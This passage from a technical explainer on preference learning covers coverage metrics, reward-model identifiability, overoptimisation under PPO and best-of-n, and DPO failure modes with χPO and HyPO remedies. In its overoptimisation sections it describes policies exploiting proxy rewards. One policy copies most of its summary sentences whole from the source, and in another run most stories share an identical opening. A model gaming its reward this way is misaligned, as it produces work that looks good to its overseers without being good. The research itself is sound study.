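*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead averages 1/p(x) over prompts, where 1/p(x) is the expected number of samples needed to see an optimal response. This average is 1,000 in the lease example if only expert answers count as optimal. It gives far more weight to the hardest prompts. If p is one half on 99 prompts and one in a million on the hundredth, pass@16 is 99% but the average number of samples is about 10,000.

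Finding no correct answer among K samples doesn't show that the policy can't produce one. If none of 16 samples is correct, the probability p that a sample is correct could still be as high as 17% at the 95% confidence level, and if none of 1,000 is, it could be as high as 0.3%. Pass@K also counts lucky guesses. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing reaches a pass@16 of 99%.

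Measured coverage also depends on the sampling set-up. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) reports that, before RL, adding instructions about how to behave raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's pass@256 from 0.512 to 0.544 but lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's from 0.633 to 0.558. About 22% of the larger model's samples ran past the length limit before RL, compared with 1% after, so some of what looks like missing coverage in such a model comes from answers being cut off.

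The choice of K, the number of attempts per task, can change which of two models looks better. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), post-trained models covered more tasks than their base models when K was small, but the base models often overtook them when K was large, mostly among the larger models. For models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, post-training increased coverage, mainly by teaching basic skills such as writing valid tool calls.

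Open-ended tasks, such as writing a wedding toast, have no answer key, so coverage on them can only be measured by proxy. One proxy is best-of-K reward, the highest reward-model score among K responses, which Meta used in its temperature test. Reward-model errors can inflate this score. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used a learned reward model to select answers to school maths problems. As the number of samples grew, the selected answer's score kept rising, but its accuracy rose and then fell. They could detect the fall because maths answers can be checked. For wedding toasts, they would have had only the rising score, which would suggest that coverage was excellent.

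The other common proxy is diversity. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026) compares base and post-trained models on open-ended questions in Japanese and Khmer. It measures the variety of three-token sequences in each model's answers and how many of the sequences in a separate set of answers also appear in them. The post-trained models scored lower on both measures, even though more of their answers were usable. Both measures depend on the total length of the text and include invalid answers, so a model can score well by writing more or by writing nonsense. They can also rate answers as diverse when only the wording varies, as in a hundred toasts that each open with the dictionary definition of a different word.

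A more direct method is to choose a kind of response that matters, sample responses from the reference policy, and count how many are of that kind. If 3 toasts out of 1,000 open with a story, the reference policy's probability of producing such a toast is probably between 0.06% and 0.9%. This method doesn't require a reward model or an answer key, but it only works for kinds of response someone has thought to look for. Chen and colleagues leave "semantic" coverage as a problem for future work; it would take account of what a model has learned about its responses as well as their probabilities.

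## What can a reward model learn when the compared responses are alike?

A reward model learns from preference pairs about the ways the two responses differ. If every toast in the dataset opens with a dictionary definition, the model can learn which definitions people like and how long a toast should be, but its score for a toast that opens with a story is an extrapolation.

### What comparisons can determine

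Bradley-Terry predictions depend only on reward gaps, and labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant c(x) to all the rewards for each prompt x doesn't change the predicted choices. A reward model could therefore score a dull toast 3 and an expert answer about a lease 1 without contradicting any label. Kim and colleagues include this unknown c(x) in their theory. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled their reward model so that the starting model's outputs had an average score of 0 and a variance of 1. The constant doesn't affect the best policy, because it multiplies the numerator of the policy's formula and the normalizer Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels.

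Adding a constant to the rewards of only some responses is more dangerous. Suppose people compare definition toasts only with each other and story toasts only with each other. Adding 5 to the reward of every story toast leaves the predicted choices in these comparisons unchanged, so the labels contain no evidence for or against the addition. But at β = 0.1, it multiplies the ratio of story toasts to definition toasts under the best policy by e^50.

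A few mixed pairs are enough to connect the two groups, but they may be too few to measure the gap between them precisely. If story toasts win all 20 of their comparisons with definition toasts, the labels suggest a gap of at least 1.8 (at 95% confidence) but set no upper limit.

### Why similar pairs carry little information

The simplest reward model is linear: r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y), where φ lists the response's features and θ holds the weights to be learned. For a pair of responses with features φ₁ and φ₂, the chance that the first one wins is p = σ(θ·(φ₁ − φ₂)). Let b be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The gradient of the label's log-likelihood with respect to θ is (b − p)(φ₁ − φ₂). Since b has variance p(1 − p), the covariance of this gradient, which statisticians call the Fisher information, is

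p(1 − p) · (φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ

The information from separate comparisons adds up, and more information makes the estimate of θ more precise. When a feature has the same value in both responses, its difference is zero, so such pairs provide no information about its weight, no matter how many are collected.

When a feature does vary, the size of the difference enters squared. If two responses differ by 0.1 instead of 1, the squared difference is 100 times smaller, so learning the weight to the same precision takes about 100 times as many comparisons. The exact factor is a little lower because close pairs have a larger p(1 − p). For a single feature whose true weight is 1, the number of comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.1 is:

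| Difference in the feature | Chance that the better response wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | No number is enough |
| 0.1 | 52% | 40,100 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1,702 |
| 1 | 73% | 509 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 228 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 1,126 |

Comparing very different responses is also inefficient, because the winner is already predictable. In this example, the most informative pair is one in which the better response wins about 92% of the time. Two samples from the same model will often be much more evenly matched.

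Features that always vary together cause another problem. Suppose longer toasts always contain more details about the couple, so that both features differ by the same amount in every pair. The labels then determine only the sum of the two weights. A reward model that puts all the weight on length fits the labels just as well as one that puts it all on details. The mistake of rewarding length becomes visible only when a policy starts writing long toasts full of padding.

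The formula describes a neural network's last layer if the features below it stay fixed. Training usually changes those features too, so a few comparisons can have effects that a linear model would not predict.

### When labellers disagree

Similar outputs are hard to choose between. In the study by Ziegler and colleagues, even the researchers agreed on the best of four outputs only about 60% of the time. Two hired labellers agreed 38% of the time on continuations meant to sound positive and 46% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts. A researcher and a labeller agreed 44% of the time on the continuations and 38% on the summaries.

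Suppose one of the four outputs is the best and labellers who miss it choose evenly among the other three. Agreement of 38% then means that each labeller picks the best output about 56% of the time, and agreement of 60% means about 76%.

Lambert describes ChatGPT asking him, during ordinary use, to choose between two answers with almost the same content. If labellers accidentally swap a share f of their answers on such close pairs, the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2f)². Swapping 10% requires about 1.6 times as many comparisons, and swapping 30% requires more than six times as many.

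When two responses have similar rewards, the worse one often wins, even without labelling mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to simulate labellers. The team sampled 300,000 pairs of responses from one language model and drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. The response with the lower true reward won 33.6% of the time, which is what a typical reward gap of about 0.7 would produce.

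Collecting more labels averages out random disagreement, but it doesn't help if the labellers share a shortcut. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on people's choices between summaries, the resulting policy copied most of its sentences whole from the source: 71% for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. The team suspected that labellers were mainly checking for copying because it was quick. Copying also has the advantage of keeping the facts right, and 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate. The team suggested asking labellers to describe a summary's problems or propose a correction. Labellers may agree that a summary has two flaws even if they disagree about which is worse.

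### When the policy moves away from the compared responses

Training can push the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, most likely ones that the reference policy rarely gave. The classic measurements of the consequences are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" judge and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses sampled from the policy, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

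The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

PPO: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and are unrelated to the KL coefficient. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to the start at about 2.7 times that distance. After fitting the best-of-n curve on up to 1,000 samples, the team correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

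Gao and colleagues argue that random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy score is real. The policy improves less than it appears to, but it doesn't get worse. They attribute most of the decline to the policy leaving the region where the reward model was trained. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training pairs but stop being better beyond some length that those pairs never reached.

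Larger proxy reward models reached higher gold scores before the decline. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models barely beat chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while using four times as many new ones improved it substantially. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL. The KL penalty worked like early stopping, since it didn't improve the gold score at any given KL, though the team warned that this might depend on their settings.

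The experiment's gold judge was right by definition, so the experiment leaves out one source of error in real RLHF, where human labellers can prefer an answer that only looks good.

### What more data and larger reward models have changed

Aouad and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with newer models and tested how much adding data would help. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. All the responses came from one 4-billion-parameter model. On new prompts, they used best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples and recorded the highest gold reward each reward model achieved.

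That peak grew roughly like √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The exact curve is uncertain because log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, but M and √M fitted much worse.

Their theory explains why the returns could fall so quickly. Suppose every response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation s, and any response could answer any prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best guess for every other response remains the average. The largest possible expected gain over a random choice is therefore the expected best of about 2M random draws, which is at most s√(2 log(1 + 2M)). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by 37%, from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The gain is also at most s√(2K) at a KL divergence of K from the reference policy. Once K is well above log M, moving further from the reference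 policy can't add much and risks overoptimisation.

The assumption of independent rewards is clearly too pessimistic, since a reward model trained on one response also learns about others. Even so, the measured curve had the predicted shape. In these experiments, though, more data meant more prompts with the same kind of pairs. Comparisons that included kinds of responses the reference policy rarely gives might have been more useful, but the experiments didn't test this.

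Larger reward models still help. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied reward models that read two stories and write a verdict. They used these models to train policies with online DPO, in which the current policy keeps producing new pairs. They then gave the policies Elo ratings based on the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge trained on votes on Reddit stories. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1,488 with a reward model of its own size and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter reward model.

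A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs was a poor predictor of how good a policy it would train. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size, but judges that answered immediately produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Among successive versions of one reasoning judge, the version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the one with 82.3%. The immediate-answer judges' advantage might be partly due to the gold judge, which also answered immediately and came from the same model family. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories, the policies trained by immediate-answer judges won 42, which is too close to half to show whether the advantage depended on the gold judge.

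Overoptimisation also persists. In one run, a policy trained with a reasoning judge reached 803 and then fell to 501. The policies also became repetitive. In the most extreme case Raychev and colleagues report, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. Two stories sampled independently from that policy would both have that opening about 88% of the time, so online DPO can keep collecting new pairs from it and learn almost nothing about better openings.

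*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier work on DPO and related methods in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes a decline at high KL for these methods.

Another approach is to train several reward models and be cautious when they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies, from 2023 and 2024, which found that such ensembles reduce overoptimisation, though the earlier one found that they don't eliminate it. But the information formula implies that if the two responses in a pair never differ in a feature, none of the reward models learns that feature's weight from the labels. When the models all start from the same pretrained network, they may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that their predictions are reliable.

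### Reward models from a different lineage

If a reward model is most reliable near its training data, the best one for a given policy may not be the one with the highest benchmark score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25% on those. The responses come from 20 language models, except for some that people wrote. Automatic checks, language models and the researchers determined which responses were good, so the benchmark doesn't measure human preference.

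The team then used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. Most of the reward models' preference pairs came from two collections. The Tülu collection has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, including responses from the Tülu SFT model. The Skywork collection has 80,000 pairs from existing datasets. The table leaves out three deliberately poor reward models.

| Reward model started from | Preference pairs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
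|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu, with or without Skywork | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu, with or without Skywork | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on the tasks in the last column. The Llama-based reward models had the best benchmark scores but barely improved that average. The Tülu-based ones raised it by about six points, even when their benchmark scores were 20 points lower. One of the Llama-based models had trained on the Tülu pairs alone, so suitable pairs weren't enough to produce the larger gain. Both starting points come from the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in later training.

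The ranking was different for best-of-16 sampling from the Tülu SFT model, where the Llama-based models did best. The two columns use different sets of tasks, so their absolute scores aren't comparable. Best-of-16 can't move far from the SFT model because its KL divergence is at most about 1.8. PPO keeps changing the policy, which gives it more chances to find responses that the reward model overrates. That fits Gao and colleagues' explanation, but Malik and colleagues didn't establish the cause, and they tested only three Llama-based models. The gap remained when they used a weaker KL penalty.

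They also found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they started from, or from related models. This held regardless of which preference pairs the reward model was trained on.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF. A team choosing a reward model for PPO would do better to apply a high-scoring model's training recipe to its own SFT model, as Malik and colleagues also advise.

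### How well reward models generalise

Reward models can still learn a great deal that their pairs don't contain. In the clearest evidence for this from Malik and colleagues, they trained different starting models on the same combined collection of pairs. A reward model built on the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 64.9 on the benchmark, while one built on the Instruct version scored 72.8. On mathematics, one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 and one built on Tülu 3 8B SFT scored 57.9. Since the pairs were the same, these differences must come from what the starting models already knew.

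More varied pairs also helped when Qwen was the starting model. Either collection alone gave a score of about 64, and the two together gave 73.3. But for the Tülu-based reward models, adding the Skywork pairs made no clear difference after PPO.

Older evidence from human labels supports the same conclusion for simple tasks. Ziegler and colleagues found that judging the policy's newer outputs didn't help on their style tasks. A reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons of the starting model's outputs had evidently generalised well enough to the newer ones.

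A reward model updated on responses from one model family can still help train a policy from another, at least with DPO. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updated a reward model using responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then used it to guide DPO training of Mistral-7B. Mistral scored up to 4.8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, than it did with the original reward model.

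The most direct test would be to train a reward model on one language model's responses and measure how often it agrees with people about another's. RewardBench 2 comes close because its responses come from many models, but the training pairs did too. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% on familiar responses to 65.7% after researchers replaced some words with random ones. Since guessing gives 50%, the model lost about 30% of its advantage over chance. But random words are a crude substitute for another model's style. The survey also cites a test on responses from a different policy, in which the rewards implied by a DPO-trained model lost up to 7% in accuracy and generalised worse than separate reward models.

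## Why does poor coverage hurt DPO more than RL with a reward model?

DPO and RL with a reward model can learn from the same preference pairs, and neither gets labels for responses outside them. But RL samples from the policy during training. If the policy starts giving a response that the reference policy would rarely give, that response appears among the samples and the KL penalty lowers its reward. DPO doesn't sample from the policy, so the policy can become more likely to give responses that appear in no pair while the loss stays the same.

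### How probability leaks out of the data

For each pair, the DPO loss depends only on how the winner's ratio π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) compares with the loser's. Halving the policy's probability for both responses doesn't change that comparison. Since probabilities sum to one, the removed probability goes to other responses, and the loss doesn't depend on which ones.

Song and colleagues built a counterexample from this with three responses. Suppose the reference policy writes two equally good toasts, y₁ and y₂, half the time each, and never writes y₃, a page of random characters. The proof generously assumes that DPO's implied reward is nearly right for each toast, although the pairs only provide information about the difference between them. If the implied reward is 0.01 too low for both and β = 0.1, the DPO policy gives each toast e^(−0.01/0.1), or 90.5%, of its probability under the best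 policy π*. The best policy only writes the two toasts, so the remaining 9.5% goes to y₃. Because the reference never writes y₃, the KL divergence is infinite and the penalised objective is minus infinity.

Without the assumption, DPO could leak any probability below 100% to y₃. But when RL uses a reward model that scores both toasts 0.01 too low, its best policy still never writes y₃.

The KL is infinite only if the reference gives y₃ a probability of exactly zero, which a real language model never does. If the reference generated y₃ one time in a million, the same leak would give a KL of about 1 and a penalty of only 0.1. The random text would be a bigger problem than the penalty, because people would get it about one time in ten.

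Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that Song and colleagues prove a policy this bad can satisfy their assumptions about DPO, but don't show that training would produce it. A similar counterexample applies to identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss, even when training minimises that loss perfectly.

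### From reward errors to lost value

The main theorems compare how much value the two methods can lose. Let J(π) be the average true reward r* minus the KL penalty, and Ĵ(π) the same objective with a learned reward r̂. Write e = r* − r̂ for the error, and π̂ for the policy that maximises Ĵ. Then

J(π*) = Ĵ(π*) + E_π*[e]

J(π̂) = Ĵ(π̂) + E_π̂[e]

Because π̂ maximises Ĵ, Ĵ(π*) is no larger than Ĵ(π̂). Subtracting the second line from the first gives

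J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E[e(x,y) − e(x,y′)]

where y comes from π* and y′ from π̂. So the loss in value is at most the difference between the average reward errors on the two policies' responses.

The learned reward, however, was fitted to the reference policy's responses. Suppose its mean squared error there is ε, and neither π* nor π̂ gives any response more than C times as often as the reference does. A pair (y,y′) is then at most C² times as likely as it would be if the reference had supplied both responses. The mean of (e(x,y) − e(x,y′))² therefore grows by at most a factor of C², and over pairs from the reference it is at most 2ε. Taking the square root gives

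J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ C√(2ε)

The coverage coefficient thus multiplies the reward error. In the lease example, where C can reach 1,000, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would require a root-mean-square reward error below 0.00007. Kim and colleagues prove a related lower bound on the data needed. To estimate the reward weights to within δ, offline DPO needs a number of comparisons at least proportional to their coverage coefficient divided by δ².

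The proof also applies to DPO, since a DPO policy is the best policy for its own implied reward. But DPO's training loss doesn't limit which responses this policy can favour, so the coverage bound C has to hold for every possible policy, a condition called global coverage. DPO's shortfall in value is then of order C_glo·√ε.

For RL, suppose the learned reward always lies between −R′ and R′. The reference policy pays no KL penalty, and π̂ scores at least as well as the reference on Ĵ. Its penalty β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) therefore can't exceed its gain in learned reward, which is at most 2R′. So

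KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β

and C only has to hold for policies inside that KL ball.

Both theorems assume that the true reward is bounded and that the learned rewards are equally accurate on the reference's responses. The RL theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy for the learned reward. But the bound R′ on the reward model is the assumption that separates the methods. Song and colleagues acknowledge that an unbounded reward model could also fail in their counterexample if it scored the random text highly enough. They defend the bound by arguing that clipping or normalising rewards is standard practice in RL, whereas DPO's implied reward is a log ratio with no natural limit.

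The formula for the best policy implies that rewards between −R′ and R′ can make a response at most e^(2R′/β) times as likely as it was under the reference. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 485 million times. A response with a reference probability of one in a trillion therefore stays below 0.05%, however much the reward model overrates it, but a one-in-a-million response could rise to 99.8%. The bound keeps RL away from extremely improbable text but restricts merely rare answers much less, so the theorem is consistent with the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured with PPO.

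### Giving DPO a penalty on its own samples

Song and colleagues also tried to repair DPO with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds the penalty λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) to the DPO loss. At each step, HyPO computes the usual loss on a batch of preference pairs, then samples new responses from the current policy and uses their log ratios to estimate the KL. This requires neither labels for the new responses nor a reward model. If the KL stays within 2R′/β, HyPO gets the same kind of guarantee as RL.

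| Starting model and task | Measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, summaries | Win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| | KL from the reference | 45 | 27 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | Win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| | KL from the reference | 69 | 49 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, chat | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| | MT-Bench | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The summarisation models were trained on Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons of Reddit summaries, and GPT-4 judged the models' summaries. The chat models were trained on UltraFeedback, which has AI labels, and both chat benchmarks also use AI judges.

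The summarisation results are better evidence than the chat results. In summarisation, HyPO beat DPO at both model sizes, averaged over three runs, while staying closer to the reference policy. In the chat experiment, HyPO also had a length penalty that DPO lacked, so the KL term may not explain all of its advantage. The Llama model had scored 8.10 on MT-Bench before this training, so HyPO avoided the damage that DPO did there but didn't improve on the starting point.

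Sampling makes HyPO slower to train than DPO. One pass over the chat data took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 hours with DPO on the same eight-GPU machine. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on summaries, so Song and colleagues think their theory may leave out part of RL's advantage. They suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

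DPO training often makes both responses in a pair less likely, including the preferred one. The loss still decreases as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. When the two responses share most of their wording, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability while the loss improves. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. According to *DPO-Shift* (2025), the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected responses also drop on test data.

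Song and colleagues argue that the fall can even be desirable, because the best response may be missing from the data. Take three responses with two features each: y₁ has the features (1, 0), y₂ has (½, ½) and y₃ has (0, 1). The reference gives each of them a third of the time, but the dataset happens to contain only comparisons of y₁ with y₂. Let the reward be 1 times the first feature plus 10 times the second, so the three responses are worth 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints these weights the other way round, which would make y₁ the best response and spoil the example.)

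The comparisons show that y₂ is 4.5 better than y₁. Moving from y₂ to y₃ changes the features by the same amount as moving from y₁ to y₂, so a linear policy extrapolates that y₃ is another 4.5 better. With β = 1, DPO raises y₃ from 33% to 98.9% and cuts y₂ to 1.1%, although y₂ was the preferred response in the data. This displacement is benign, and a rule that kept y₂'s probability from falling would have made the policy worse.

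Extrapolation can go wrong even if the reference covers every response. Gopalan and colleagues give an example of a policy with one adjustable number, θ. It produces responses a, b and c with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, and the responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. At the start θ is 0, so each response has a probability of one third. Suppose almost all the comparisons are between a and c. They indicate that a's reward is higher by 1, and at β = 1 DPO fits this gap by setting θ to 1. That raises the probability of a to 67%, but it also cuts that of b, the best response, to 9%. The average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. RL with an accurate reward model would have lowered θ below 0 instead.

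Global coverage holds in this example with C = 3, so Gopalan and colleagues conclude that it isn't sufficient for DPO. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that DPO's implied reward is accurate on the reference's responses. That assumption fails here because the policy has only one adjustable number and can't express the true rewards. Language models have billions of parameters, but still far fewer than the number of possible responses, so the same problem could arise on a smaller scale.

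According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), RL can beat DPO when the policy network is too limited to represent the best policy, but it can lose this advantage when the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward. The paper suggests that the first problem is likely to be more common when the two networks are the same size. A reward model only has to score whole responses, while a DPO policy has to express the reward token by token, combined with the reference policy's probabilities.

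### Pessimism

Another approach is to use a pessimistic algorithm, which judges each policy by the lowest reward that is plausible given the comparisons. This keeps it from favoring a policy because it overestimated the reward of a response that nobody compared. Zhan and colleagues prove that an algorithm of this kind can compete with any target policy that the data cover, whether or not the data cover other policies. But Song and colleagues point out that the algorithm is computationally intractable and hard to apply to language models.

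Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, get a similar guarantee from a small change to DPO. Their method, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), replaces each log(π/π_ref) in the loss with

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)

and clips the resulting differences. The new term corresponds to a penalty based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which amounts to penalising the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty lets the best policy make a response up to about e^10, or 22,000, times as likely as under the reference. With the new penalty the limit is about 11, up to a constant factor.

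This average ratio is the right thing to penalise because it controls how well reward estimates transfer. If e is the reward error, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[|e|] = E_ref[(π/π_ref) · |e|] ≤ √(E_π[π/π_ref] · E_ref[e²])

In the lease example, the target's average ratio is 640. If the reward estimate has a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on the reference's answers, its average error on the target's answers is at most about 0.25. A policy whose reward estimate could be badly wrong has a large average ratio, so it also receives a large penalty.

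Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. The reference policy produces a₀ half the time, a₁ and a₂ each with probability 1/(2n), and a₃ otherwise. The reward is 0.5 for a₀ and 0 for a₃. One of a₁ and a₂ has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, and the learner has to work out which from n comparisons. For large n, there is about a 14% chance that neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in any comparison, in which case the learner has to guess.

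Suppose n is 1,000 and the guess is wrong, so the learned reward assigns 1 to a response whose true reward is 0. At β = 0.05, DPO gives that response 96% of the time, and its average reward is 0.48 lower than that of a policy that always gives a₀. χPO gives it about 0.5% of the time, and its average reward is only 0.003 lower. A larger β helps DPO, but DPO then gives the worthless a₃ more often. Even at its best setting, near β = 0.15, DPO's average reward is 0.03 lower than that of always giving a₀.

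The DPO policy at β = 0.05 also shows catastrophic displacement. The probability of a₀ falls from 50% to 4%, although a₀ is the better response in every comparison between different responses.

A separate reward model wouldn't help here, because RL with the same wrong reward and a KL penalty has the same best policy as DPO. Song and colleagues also suspect that coverage of the best policy alone isn't enough for RL with a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues show that RL also gets the stronger guarantee if it uses the χ² penalty.

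With a suitable β, χPO's average reward is guaranteed to fall short of any chosen policy's by at most an amount of order √(𝒞/n), where 𝒞 is that policy's average ratio. This bound omits some factors, including one that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on 𝒞, which is unknown. The guarantee also requires the Bradley-Terry model. Without it, Huang and colleagues prove that coverage of the best policy alone is not enough for any algorithm. Pessimism only protects against bad guesses, so if the best answer is missing from the data, χPO can at most match the best policy that the data cover well.

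They tested χPO on Reddit summaries, training a 1-billion-parameter model on human comparisons and using GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Passes over the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The first row is a standard setup for DPO, and the difference there is within the noise. But a poor choice of β or too much training harms χPO far less than DPO. A team that already tunes DPO carefully may gain little from switching.

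### Simpler changes to the loss

Several groups have proposed adding an SFT loss to DPO, which rewards the policy for keeping the reference's responses likely. This is equivalent to a KL penalty in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), and it needs no samples from the new policy. It would fix the leak of probability in the three-response counterexample, because lowering the probability of both toasts would raise the loss.

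But Huang and colleagues prove that it fails in their four-response example, where the learner chooses between two policies, one favouring a₁ and the other a₂. The reference gives a₁ and a₂ equally often, so the SFT loss is the same for both policies and can't break the tie. Existing guarantees for this method assume that any blend of two available policies is also available, which would allow a compromise. Huang and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic for language models.

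The shape of the preference loss also matters. DPO's logistic loss keeps falling as the gap between the winner's and the loser's log ratios grows, so training on a fixed set of labels can widen the gap indefinitely. IPO's squared loss has a target for the gap and penalises overshooting it. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) compared the two on Reddit summaries, using a 770-million-parameter model, human comparisons for training and an AI judge. Both improved at first, but DPO peaked at around 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while IPO stayed near its peak. By the end, the average gap was about 73 for DPO and 5 for IPO. A gap of 73 means that training changed the odds between winner and loser by a factor of more than 10^31, far more than human labels could justify.

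Agarwal and colleagues also prove a bound for this whole family of methods that appears to need coverage of the best policy only:

KL(π* ‖ π̂) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2) · Cε/c

Here ε is how far the loss is from its minimum, C measures coverage of the best policy, and c is the curvature of the loss, which for DPO shrinks exponentially as the gap grows. The bound is consistent with Song and colleagues' result that DPO needs global coverage, because it also assumes that every response has a probability of at least e^(−R/4) under the reference, which is itself global coverage. For 200-token responses, where some probabilities are below 10^−940, the factor e^R would be at least 10^3760. The bound still helps explain why the loss's curvature matters.

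The largest models in any of these tests have 8 billion parameters. Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. The original model scored 25.4%. DPO raised this to 27.1%, IPO to 31.7%, and DPOP, a DPO variant designed to stop preferred responses from losing probability, to 32.6%.

AuxDPO, the method the paper proposes, reached 39.3%. It gives each response in the dataset an adjustable number to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. A penalty applies when these numbers absorb anything that should change the policy. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, with a correct and an incorrect answer in each, the gap narrowed, with AuxDPO at 52.0% and DPO at 46.6%. The variants' larger advantage on unfamiliar questions suggests that changing the loss can improve generalisation.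 However, the experiment didn't vary how well the reference policy covered good answers, and it didn't include HyPO or χPO.

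## What can RLHF do about responses the reference almost never gives?

RLHF can make a rare good response common, but the response first has to appear in training. A response can have most of the probability under the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective and still never appear in a training batch.

Suppose the reference gives a certain answer one time in a million, and its reward is 1 higher than that of every other answer. The formula for π* then gives:

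| β | Share of the best policy | Gain over the reference policy in the penalised objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.002 |
| 0.07 | 62% | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 0.86 |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the probability that the best policy gives the answer from about 2% to nearly 100%. At β = 0.1, a policy that never gives the answer scores only 0.002 below the best policy on the objective.

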